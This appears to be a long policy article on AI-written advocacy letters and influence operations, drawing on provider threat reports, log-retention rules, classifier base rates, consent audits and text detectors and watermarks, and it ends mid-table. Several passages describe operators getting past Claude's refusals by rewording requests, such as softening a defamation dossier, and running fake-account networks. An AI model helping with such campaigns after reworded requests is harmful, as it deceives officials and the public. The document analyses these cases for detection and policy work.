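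Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before it had built a real audience. But the report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so LKM must have kept its access for at least 11 weeks after the September 11 articles. That is long enough for the car-wash campaign to begin and end.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, more closely resembles an advocacy vendor because it sold access to a platform. It used Claude Code to build dashboards that controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users before they began political work. The company also loaded census data and millions of voter records to target each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. It ran a fake news site and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

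Claude refused some of these requests, including one for a dossier it identified as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems and removed it. Anthropic's current ban on building tools for deceptive campaigns fits this case well, since Claude's most useful contribution was the software, not the posts.

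BBS's dashboards recorded millions of views and other reactions for a senior Malaysian official's account. Anthropic couldn't verify the figures because they came from the seller's own tools. One setting let the user choose how many artificial views each target would get. Clients of such a company can't easily check its figures either, and may be paying for an audience made up of the company's own accounts.

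Anthropic rates an influence operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure among researchers. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic placed both LKM and BBS in Category Two because their content appeared in several places but real communities didn't seem to pick it up.

### A Kenyan marketer and a UN testimony

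Another of Anthropic's cases more closely resembles the car-wash campaign because it concerned a utility's prices. A user in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

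The user had already decided on the message and often supplied draft tweets, so Claude mainly added volume and made the tweets look authentic. An advocacy vendor that asks a model for thousands of versions of one letter wants much the same thing, although it may have a real supporter for each version. The Kenyan user also applied the same template to retail brands, under the name "Elkins Marketer". Anthropic thought the political work was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement.

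OpenAI prompted that investigation by telling Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then found and removed the Claude account, whose posts had reached only Category One. As the earlier enforcement cases showed, a banned customer can often switch models, but that is harder if providers warn one another. Anthropic didn't learn who the operator was, so it could struggle to recognise the same person behind a new account.

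In the operation that most resembled a false letter, an operator whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write complete testimony for two named people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. The operator specified that neither speech should mention the UAE, which UN experts had criticised over its conduct in Sudan. The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make the testimony seem to come from independent local witnesses.

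It is unclear whether anyone gave the speeches. In its summary, Anthropic mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its detailed account it says it couldn't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. If the two speakers knew and accepted what they were reading, they were in a similar position to a resident who sends an edited letter without knowing or mentioning who paid for it. Using the Sudanese organisation's name without permission would be impersonation either way.

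### Earlier firms for hire

Threat reports have described companies like these before. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and complained on X that data centers were raising household electricity bills. They also uploaded a report on how to create accounts that social media platforms wouldn't detect. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

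OpenAI needs data centers, so it has an interest in linking opposition to them with China. But it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had and didn't appear to have shifted public opinion.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. According to Babel's *OpenAI has blocked accounts on ChatGPT linked to Russian propaganda*, the main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer unnamed clients, including running accounts on X. The user also generated seven tweets with one request. OpenAI found that different accounts had posted six of them, and views ranged from 57 to more than 150,000 per tweet. The accounts' existing popularity probably explains much of the difference, since the same model wrote all the tweets together.

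Providers reported at least three commercial cases in 2025. Anthropic's first threat report described a service that ran more than 100 fake personas for several political clients and used Claude to decide when each one should like, share or comment on a post. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that June, described a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write short spam comments about national politics. That October, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described the return of a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier, and said the activity looked like the work of a marketing company.

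The best-known early example is Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI and Meta said in May 2024 that they had disrupted its network of fake accounts. The accounts posted about the war in Gaza while posing as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens (Michigan Public, 2024).

All these firms wanted to influence people through websites or social media. An advocacy vendor instead sends its messages to a few officials and usually claims that the people named on them are real.

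### Counting the cases

The table covers three reports on influence operations from June to September 2026. Each operation that the provider describes under its own heading counts as one case, even if several accounts took part. A case is commercial if the provider attributes it to a company working for clients. It is domestic if the operators and their main audience were in the same country. The last two columns count cases involving letters or written comments to officials, and cases involving a company that sells advocacy software.

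| Report | Influence cases | Commercial firm | Domestic | Letters or comments to officials | Advocacy vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable, but no reasonable change to the rules would add an advocacy vendor. The Kenyan case would be a fourth commercial one if the marketer was running a firm. An Iranian case combines three state institutions that wanted to influence people at home and abroad, so it could count as a third domestic case. Including spoken testimony would put the UN speeches in the column for officials.

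OpenAI published six more influence cases in 2026. Four are in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the February report that covers Rybar, and two are in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October. One of the October cases was a Russian operation in Latin America that set up a fake research center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's local employees appeared not to know who they were working for. They did real research in good faith, much as a real supporter might sign a letter without knowing who the client is.

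The February report also includes emails to US state officials, though OpenAI didn't classify them as an influence operation. Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT draft the emails in the names of employees of a Hong Kong consulting firm, not constituents with a view on a bill. OpenAI thought the emails resembled social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access.

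Google's reports are harder to compare because they concentrate on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) led with malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs, and the May 2026 edition led with attackers who use AI to exploit software flaws. The 2026 edition draws partly on Google's work helping organisations respond to security incidents, and a water district that receives 10,000 letters would have no reason to ask for that help.

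### Why no advocacy vendor appears

Vendors may rarely misuse the models. Many have real supporters, and a dishonest vendor can forge letters without AI. If misuse is rare, few people should disown letters sent in their names, and vendors should be able to produce good records of consent. People in California, North Carolina and New Mexico have disowned messages, so false letters are common enough to have caused several disputes. But nobody has shown that an AI model wrote any of those messages, so misuse of the models could still be rare.

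Providers may also be unable to see the misuse. If so, they would mainly catch operators who give themselves away in their requests or publish the results publicly, and most of the cases fit that description well. An operator in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce false political stories named a program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The Iranian users hid their location but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. LKM's requests looked more like ordinary publishing, but investigators could compare its public websites. A request for a car-wash letter contains no such clue, and the letter goes to an official's inbox.

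If providers' limited visibility is the problem, tips should matter a great deal, and they did in two of Anthropic's nine cases. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic to an operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Public agencies could provide similar tips by sending providers copies of letters that their supposed senders disown.

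Investigators may also be looking mainly for foreign governments. OpenAI introduces its June report by describing its work against "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". Outside researchers often read the reports with the same interest. For example, Tisler (2026) uses them in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* to study how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics. If so, we would expect few domestic cases and almost none from the United States. Only two of the 12 cases in the table are clearly domestic, and the providers didn't place any of the operators in the United States.

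Foreign operators are also easier to ban. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China or Russia, so a user there breaks its rules just by logging in, while an American vendor with a business account is allowed access. Still, a preference for foreign cases can't fully explain the absence of vendors from the reports, because both companies define influence operations broadly enough to include domestic ones and have published several domestic cases.

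Finally, providers may deal with lawful customers in private, as OpenAI did at first with FiscalNote. This would produce warnings and quiet product changes, but few public cases. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) offers some support for this explanation. The company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions that year, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, bans. Most violations concerned political campaigning, which Anthropic still prohibited, and the company named none of the customers.

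However, Anthropic named LKM and BBS, which were both operating businesses, so it is evidently willing to expose a company when it has strong evidence of fake people. It might be more reluctant if the dispute were about whether a real person understood a tick-box.

Poor visibility has the best support of the four explanations because it accounts for both which cases investigators found and how they found them, though the other explanations could easily be true as well. A provider could learn more by reviewing the accounts of every advocacy vendor it can identify and asking each for a sample of consent records. Nearly all the vendors would have good records if misuse is rare, while some vendors with ordinary-looking requests would have none if misuse is hard to see. Obvious violations that nobody had noticed would suggest that investigators had been looking elsewhere, and many past warnings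 on file would suggest that the provider had been enforcing its rules privately.

### Monitoring and tests for the 2026 midterms

OpenAI set up an Election Operations Center for the November 2026 US midterms. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that the center was to stay active until all votes had been counted. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would bring the company's teams together to respond quickly to problems and enforce its policies. Other AI companies took similar steps, an approach Newton (2026) calls "an old playbook" in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*.

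Much of OpenAI's election work concerned false information about voting. ChatGPT took voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and results from the Associated Press. When someone asked for a picture that might discourage voting, such as long lines at a polling place, ChatGPT produced a cartoon instead of a realistic image. OpenAI also restated its ban on scaled campaign messages, but the ban doesn't clearly cover letters to a water board, and the board may vote when no election center is open.

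OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it restricted during the midterms. After the 2024 election, it said it had seen no evidence that influence operations aimed at that election had used its models to attract viral engagement or build lasting audiences. This is useful evidence about social media campaigns, but less so about letter campaigns, which don't need to go viral.

Anthropic has published more about how its models behave in tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8 percent on the 600 election requests in April 2026, which amounts to one mistake. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one, and only the first kind of mistake would help a forger.

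Opus 4.7 scored 94 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 percent in longer simulated influence operations, but these scores may be less reassuring against an operator who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten would be 46 percent for Opus and 65 percent for Sonnet. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may attract attention. But persistence did help BBS and the operator in the Central African Republic. When Claude objected to a politically biased staff scoring system, that operator described it in neutral terms.

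Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic concluded that these two models would still need substantial human direction. A vendor can provide that direction because it already has staff, software and a list of names, and it doesn't need a model to run the whole campaign if it only wants 10,000 letters.

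### What the reports leave out

The cases can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic warns that its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse." A vendor that quietly reused a customer list might be too ordinary to include. Three of the 12 cases are commercial, but that doesn't mean companies run a quarter of all influence operations.

Providers could publish broader figures, as Anthropic has for hacking. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, 67.3 percent of which had used AI to write malware. No provider appears to have published a similar analysis of accounts banned for influence operations.

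The closest figure is Anthropic's count of about 100 election-related actions in 2024, which doesn't separate warnings from bans. It is also hard to convert into a rate. Anthropic says elections accounted for less than 0.5 percent of Claude's use for most of the year and just over 1 percent shortly before the US vote, but it doesn't say how many users or conversations that represents.

The reports also contain little about mistakes. They omit how many accounts investigators suspected and then cleared, how many customers appealed, and how many bans the provider reversed. Anthropic's write-ups of LKM and BBS don't appear to include a response from either company. The evidence against both seems strong, with dozens of fake newsrooms in one case and about 1,000 fake accounts in the other, but a dispute over whether supporters had consented would be less clear-cut.

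The Breakout Scale isn't much help in assessing letter campaigns either, because it mostly measures how far content spreads in public. A campaign that sends 20,000 emails to one agency might score no higher than the Kenyan tweets if nobody else sees the emails. Evidence that a campaign affected policy can raise its score, but such evidence is hard to get, as the dispute over the South Coast vote showed.

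For advocacy, the most useful additions would be annual totals of how many vendors a provider reviewed, asked for proof of consent, cleared, warned or banned. The provider could publish these without naming a customer. Even totals of zero would be useful, because outsiders could tell from them whether anyone had looked.

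## What a provider can see when a vendor sends the letters

A provider reviewing an advocacy vendor would start with its own records, which show in detail how the model wrote a letter but contain almost nothing about the person whose name is on it. The provider usually deletes these records within a month, and it may have agreed not to keep them at all. If the vendor uses the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the records instead.

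### What reaches the provider

Suppose the car-wash vendor has a direct account with a provider. For each letter, its software sends the same instructions, along with a prompt for that resident. The instructions might tell the model to write to the water board as a local resident, oppose the recycling rule and stay under 250 words. The prompt might add that the resident has washed a van on Mill Road for eleven years. The model's draft goes back to the vendor, and everything after that happens on the vendor's computers.

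| Fact about the campaign | Does it reach the provider? |
|---|---|
| The vendor's name, contact and billing details | Yes |
| Standing instructions and prompts | Yes |
| The model's draft of each letter | Yes |
| Number and timing of requests | Yes |
| Which association is paying | Only if the vendor mentions it |
| Where the residents' names came from | Only if the vendor mentions it |
| Whether a resident consented | No |
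| Whether a resident edited the draft | Only if the edits go back through the model |
| Whether anyone sent the letter | Only if the model itself operates the email software |

If a vendor instructs the model to make up a personal detail for each resident, the provider can tell from those instructions that the letters will contain false statements, but it still can't see whether the residents agreed to send one.

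Timing is a weaker clue. When residents edit drafts on a web page, requests should arrive throughout the day, and some people will ask for a second version. Requests for letters generated from a list of names might all arrive in one night. But an honest vendor might also prepare drafts overnight because batch processing is cheaper, and a dishonest one could spread its requests out.

Vendors can also help providers tell end users apart. OpenAI lets customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string of characters that stands for one user. It tells customers to create the string by hashing the person's username or email address, which means scrambling it so that the result doesn't reveal who the person is. OpenAI can then block a user who misbehaves without cutting off the whole vendor. It recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them. Anthropic and Meta also accept them,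 according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide from Vercel, a company that passes requests to several providers.

If all 10,000 car-wash letters had the same identifier, an employee probably generated them, but if each had a different one, residents may have used the letter editor themselves. However, the vendor creates the identifiers, so it could make one for every name on a bought list. The identifiers help protect an honest vendor from a bad user, but they are much less useful if the vendor is forging the letters.

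### From a classifier to a suspension

Microsoft has published an account of how it monitors the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. Classifiers score prompts and outputs for harmful content. Other software looks for patterns in each customer's traffic, such as how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer keeps trying to get around the safeguards. An AI model then checks a sample of the suspicious material, and employees may review cases where its confidence is too low.

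If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or recurs.

Anthropic can also slow down or limit a customer's access. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Amazon may email a customer to ask how it is using a model, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. The customer's answer could provide information that isn't in the traffic. For example, a reviewer suspicious of the car-wash vendor could ask it to show that the residents had agreed.

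The difficulty is getting a reviewer to look, because even 10,000 polite letters about car washes don't form a pattern of harmful content. A classifier for advocacy letters, like the one OpenAI said it was building in 2023, would detect letter campaigns but wouldn't show which of them are forged.

### How long the records last

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

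Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days in most cases. If its classifiers flag them as violations, it keeps them for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Five years after a campaign, Anthropic might therefore know that it had flagged a vendor but not what the vendor had written.

A dispute can take much longer than thirty days to surface, and the one in Southern California took more than six months. If a model did write the emails there and no classifier flagged them, a provider with today's retention periods would have deleted its copies long before the press investigated. It would probably still have billing records showing that the vendor was a customer.

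Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or outputs after processing them. OpenAI must approve these customers, and it makes them responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. An advocacy vendor with such an agreement would have to police its clients and supporters, but OpenAI would have no log for checking the vendor's own conduct. However, OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention for batch requests, which it stores until the customer deletes them.

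Zero retention also makes patterns harder to see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. OpenAI is introducing Private Safety Processing, in which software compares related interactions but staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. If the system flagged the car-wash vendor, no one at OpenAI could read the vendor's instructions unless the vendor chose to share them.

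By contrast, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum data retention period of 30 days for its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, even when customers rent them from a cloud company. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

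That rule makes little difference to advocacy letters, because a vendor can write them with a cheaper model that isn't on the list, such as Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic is also introducing a way for businesses to keep the logs for these models themselves. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that look for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords, and send warnings directly to the customer. This is useful to a bank with a stolen password, but a vendor that is forging letters already knows about the misuse and has every reason to ignore a warning.

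### Who holds the logs when a cloud company sells the model

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models. The table shows who holds a vendor's requests under the usual terms, though special agreements may change this.

| Model and seller | What the company keeps | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model from OpenAI | Requests, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Claude from Anthropic | Requests, up to 30 days; flagged ones, up to two years | Anthropic |
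| OpenAI model from Amazon | Flagged requests, up to 30 days | Amazon |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from Amazon | Nothing | Nobody |
| Claude Fable from Amazon | All requests, up to 30 days | Amazon |
| OpenAI model from Microsoft | Suspicious requests selected for human review | Microsoft |
| Claude from Microsoft | Depends on the customer's terms with Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Gemini from Google | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google |
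| OpenAI flagship model from Google | All requests, up to 30 days | Google |
| Claude Fable from Google | All requests, up to 30 days | Google, and possibly Anthropic |

Amazon doesn't currently share customers' prompts or outputs with the companies that make the models, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Microsoft doesn't make them available to OpenAI either. But when Microsoft sells Claude, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. Anthropic's safety staff may then review flagged content, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

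Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that Google holds the logs for OpenAI's flagship models, but OpenAI decides which customers can have zero data retention. Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of how customer data is handled for Claude Fable 5. Google tells customers they must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud.

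If a vendor that uses Claude through Amazon broke Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic would depend on Amazon to notice. Amazon may have no stored letters to check if the vendor uses an older model. A water district that received a forged letter would also have trouble knowing where to complain, because the letter doesn't show which model wrote it or which company sold the vendor access.

### What a flag is worth

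Even a provider with complete logs would have trouble picking out the dishonest vendors. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000 advocacy accounts, and 20 of them send letters in the names of people who never agreed to them. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the dishonest accounts and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would therefore flag 18 dishonest accounts and 49 honest ones, so only about 27 percent of its flags would be correct.

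Most of the flags are wrong because honest accounts are much more common. The classifier would still be useful, because staff could investigate 67 accounts instead of 1,000 and would miss only two dishonest ones. But if the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off 49 honest vendors to stop 18 dishonest ones. For at least half the flags to be right, the classifier could flag at most 18 honest accounts, or 1.8 percent of them.

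This calculation assumes that dishonest accounts use the model differently from honest ones. The classifier is 18 times as likely to flag a dishonest account as an honest one, so a flag multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 18, from 1:49 to 18:49. If honest and dishonest accounts send identical prompts, in the same numbers and at the same times, the classifier must flag both at the same rate, so a flag doesn't change the odds.

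| Share of accounts flagged | Dishonest accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of both groups | 1 | 49 | 2 percent |
| 90 percent of both groups | 18 | 882 | 2 percent |

Staff would do just as well picking accounts at random, since 2 percent of all accounts are dishonest. A more powerful classifier wouldn't help, because the data doesn't contain the information that would distinguish dishonest accounts from honest ones.

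Real forgers probably fall in between, since some will ask the model to invent details or be careless in other ways. But a small difference between honest and dishonest accounts doesn't help much. If the classifier flagged 10 percent of the dishonest accounts and 5 percent of the honest ones, it would find 2 dishonest accounts and 49 honest ones, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be right.

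### Where the missing facts could come from

A provider could vet vendors before they send any letters, as OpenAI did for all applications until 2022. It could ask how the vendor gets consent, what records it keeps, and whether its software can send a letter without the resident clicking. Anthropic already has verification programs through which some customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar program for advocacy might let verified vendors write letters in bulk and limit everyone else to small numbers.

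Vetting would probably stop some careless vendors. But a vendor could lie about its product, or it could pass vetting honestly and take on a client with a stolen customer list a year later.

The provider's contract could let it or an outside auditor check a vendor's conduct by picking letters at random and asking for the consent record behind each one. A small sample would usually detect widespread forgery. If 10 percent of the residents in a campaign hadn't agreed, a random sample of 20 letters would include at least one of theirs 88 percent of the time. If only 1 percent hadn't agreed, the chance would fall to 18 percent.

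A vendor willing to forge letters might also forge the records. The auditor could contact the residents, but few may reply, as the Southern California air agency found. Internet addresses may be a better check. If a vendor claimed that residents had used its web page from home, its records would look odd if they showed thousands of comments coming from 17 addresses, as happened in New Mexico.

A good consent record would contain the page the resident saw, the final text of the letter, the time they approved it, and evidence that they controlled the email address, such as a click on a confirmation link. A provider would have to check this record after the model writes the letter, because nobody can approve a text that doesn't exist yet.

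To prevent vendors from making up records after a complaint, the provider could require a digital fingerprint of each record on the day the letter goes out. This is a short code, computed from the record, that no longer matches if anyone changes the record. If the vendor mixed in a random number, the provider could learn nothing about the resident from the code. A vendor could still fake the record that day, but it would have to plan the fraud in advance and make the details consistent.

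Complaints from recipients would help because they contain information that never passes through the API. Suppose agencies report disowned letters from 10 of the 20 dishonest accounts in the example, and from 10 of the 980 honest ones because some supporters forget what they sent. Half of the accounts with complaints would then be dishonest, compared with 2 percent of all accounts, even if honest and dishonest vendors used identical prompts. The provider could ask only the 20 vendors with complaints for consent records.

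A provider could also search its logs for the exact text of a disowned letter, which is more reliable than guessing from the style whether AI wrote it. The search would work only if the agency complained to the right company before the logs expired and nobody had edited the letter much. Microsoft has a portal where people can report abuse of the OpenAI models it sells, and Anthropic has an email address for reports of harmful output. Campaigners could use these channels to make false complaints about their opponents, so a provider should treat a complaint as a reason to ask for records, not as proof.

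### What the checks would cost

Consent records are sensitive because they connect people's names and addresses to their political opinions. If a provider collected them from every vendor, it would have a list of who supports what across hundreds of campaigns. Hackers could steal the list, and a government could demand it. Some supporters of a group that campaigns on immigration or abortion might reasonably decide not to write because of that risk.

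Keeping prompts longer has a similar drawback. OpenAI offers zero retention partly because its customers handle health data and other sensitive information. A patients' group could ask for it for the same reason, since its supporters' letters may describe their illnesses. A safer option is for vendors to keep the records and show an auditor only a small sample, using the fingerprints to discourage tampering.

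Mistaken suspensions would also hurt lawful advocacy groups. A group that loses its vendor for the week before a vote misses that week of lobbying, even if the provider later restores the account. Providers could reduce the damage by asking for records before suspending a vendor, unless the evidence of forgery is strong.

Providers also have political interests. If a group opposing an OpenAI data center, such as the one in New Mexico, used a vendor that relied on OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to audit the group's campaign. An outside auditor who picked campaigns at random would be easier to trust.

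The provider probably wouldn't pay for all this itself. An hour of a reviewer's time could easily cost more than the $41 the car-wash campaign brings in, so a provider might charge vendors for the review or decide that the industry isn't worth serving. A large vendor can spread the cost of an audit over hundreds of campaigns, while a small one might have to raise its prices or close.

Small companies may already face closer monitoring. Google logs suspicious Gemini prompts from customers on its standard online terms. By default, it exempts customers with a master agreement, which larger companies are presumably more likely to have.

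A provider could spare small vendors by asking for consent records only when a campaign exceeds, say, 1,000 letters. Dishonest vendors would then have a reason to split a campaign among several accounts. Anthropic prohibits using multiple accounts to avoid detection, and might notice several accounts sending the same instructions. It would be much harder to spot a vendor that sent 900 requests to each of a dozen providers, because each would see only a small part of the campaign.

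## What the receiving agency can detect

Even if a vendor splits the car-wash campaign among a dozen providers, the water district receives all 10,000 letters. Each comes with a name, usually an address, and technical details such as the sending account and time. The district can't see the prompts or the vendor's consent records. Much of the research on this problem concerns whether a reader or a program can recognise AI-written text, but that is a poor way to find out whether the people named on the letters agreed to send them.

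### Whether officials can recognise AI-written letters

Two experiments with now-obsolete models suggest that officials mostly can't detect AI-generated comments. In October 2019, Idaho was seeking federal permission to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss describes training the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in other states. The model produced 179,034 new comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

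A simple program submitted these comments to the federal website over four days, and they made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 received. The website seems to have blocked the program's internet address after 897 submissions, so the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew all the program's comments.

Weiss also asked 108 people, recruited online, to sort a sample of the comments into human and machine. All of them had passed a short test with obvious examples. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, about what chance would give. They recognised 67 percent of the human comments but only 31 percent of the machine comments, so their main error was mistaking machine comments for human ones. They doubted some real comments because of typing errors or because the sender had left in the instructions from a form letter.

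These readers spent about 13 seconds on each comment and weren't Medicaid officials, who might have done better. But expertise would help little with some comments. One supposed author claimed to have been a social worker for over 35 years, which is as hard to check from the text as the van on Mill Road.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, the Cornell researchers mentioned earlier, ran an experiment on state legislators, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, generated its own letters using theirs as examples. The researchers emailed 32,398 letters to about 7,200 legislators and compared how often the student-written and GPT-3 letters got replies.

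Overall, reply rates differed by only 2 percent. Legislators answered the AI's emails about as often as the students' on gun control, health and education. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for AI emails was at most 4 percent lower. The students' emails weren't sincere letters from constituents either, since the researchers had them written for both sides of each issue.

Some legislators noticed mistakes. One email came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father, and others lacked any detail about the district. Current models rarely make the first kind of mistake, and a vendor can prevent the second by including each resident's town in the prompt. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies in which people identified AI text correctly only 50 to 55 percent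 of the time.

### How much AI-written mail agencies receive

Many real people now use AI when they write to government. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its method estimates how much of a large collection of text AI wrote or substantially changed, without classifying any single complaint. It attributed 17.7 percent of the text to AI by August 2024. It also attributed 1.5 percent to AI before ChatGPT existed, which gives an idea of its error. The AI share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees.

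The study didn't check who sent the complaints, but people usually write to the bureau about problems with their own finances, so most were probably genuine. The figure is also more than two years old and may well be higher now.

A much smaller study, the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, covers 144 comments on proposed rules in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings. The institute had Claude write the article. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 131 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. In one mixed comment, from a satellite company, the opening legal arguments looked human and the more routine later sections looked like AI. Most of the comments came from companies and trade groups, so the result is weak evidence about mass letter campaigns.

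### How detectors and watermarks work

Pangram and its competitor Originality.ai are classifiers trained on large numbers of labelled human and AI texts to recognize the patterns that distinguish the two. GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are, according to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested all three.

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models favour likely words. GPTZero also measures how much predictability varies, since people tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones.

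Form letters are a problem for AI detectors because they are full of stock phrases, such as "I am writing to urge you to". *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often mistake formulaic human writing for AI. A detector could therefore flag a letter from an honest supporter who used a template that a person wrote years ago.

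A watermark is a hidden pattern that the provider adds while the model is writing. In a common design, software uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows how the software divides the words can count the green ones. (In practice, the software divides up tokens rather than whole words.)

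Suppose a watermarked model picks green tokens 65 percent of the time, while a person would pick them 50 percent of the time. A 250-word letter has about 333 tokens, of which about 216 would be green if the model wrote it. About one in 50 million letters of that length written by people would reach that number by chance. For 50-word messages written by people, about one in 140 would reach 65 percent by chance. If the district received 10,000 of these short messages from people who hadn't used AI, it would wrongly flag about 70.

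Watermarks only work if the provider adds them, and it is hard to tell which providers do so today. In 2023, Kreps and Kriner wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were experimenting with them. Google said in 2024 that it was watermarking text from its Gemini app, but a vendor would normally use an API instead of the app. OpenAI said that year that it had built a text watermark but hadn't released it, partly because people could remove it by having another model reword the text. A vendor running a downloaded model can leave the watermark out.

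California requires large AI developers to offer a free tool for recognising images, audio and video made by their models, but not text. The bill prompted by the Southern California emails would let agencies use those tools to check for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026). The tools would be useful if a fake resident appeared at a board meeting by video, but not for checking 10,000 emails.

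### Error rates on short and edited letters

The best commercial detectors are now accurate on text written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested them on 1,992 human passages and matching AI versions. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words, including some in which the AI had imitated a particular author. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined research-paper summaries that people had written and an AI had then lightly edited.

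| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
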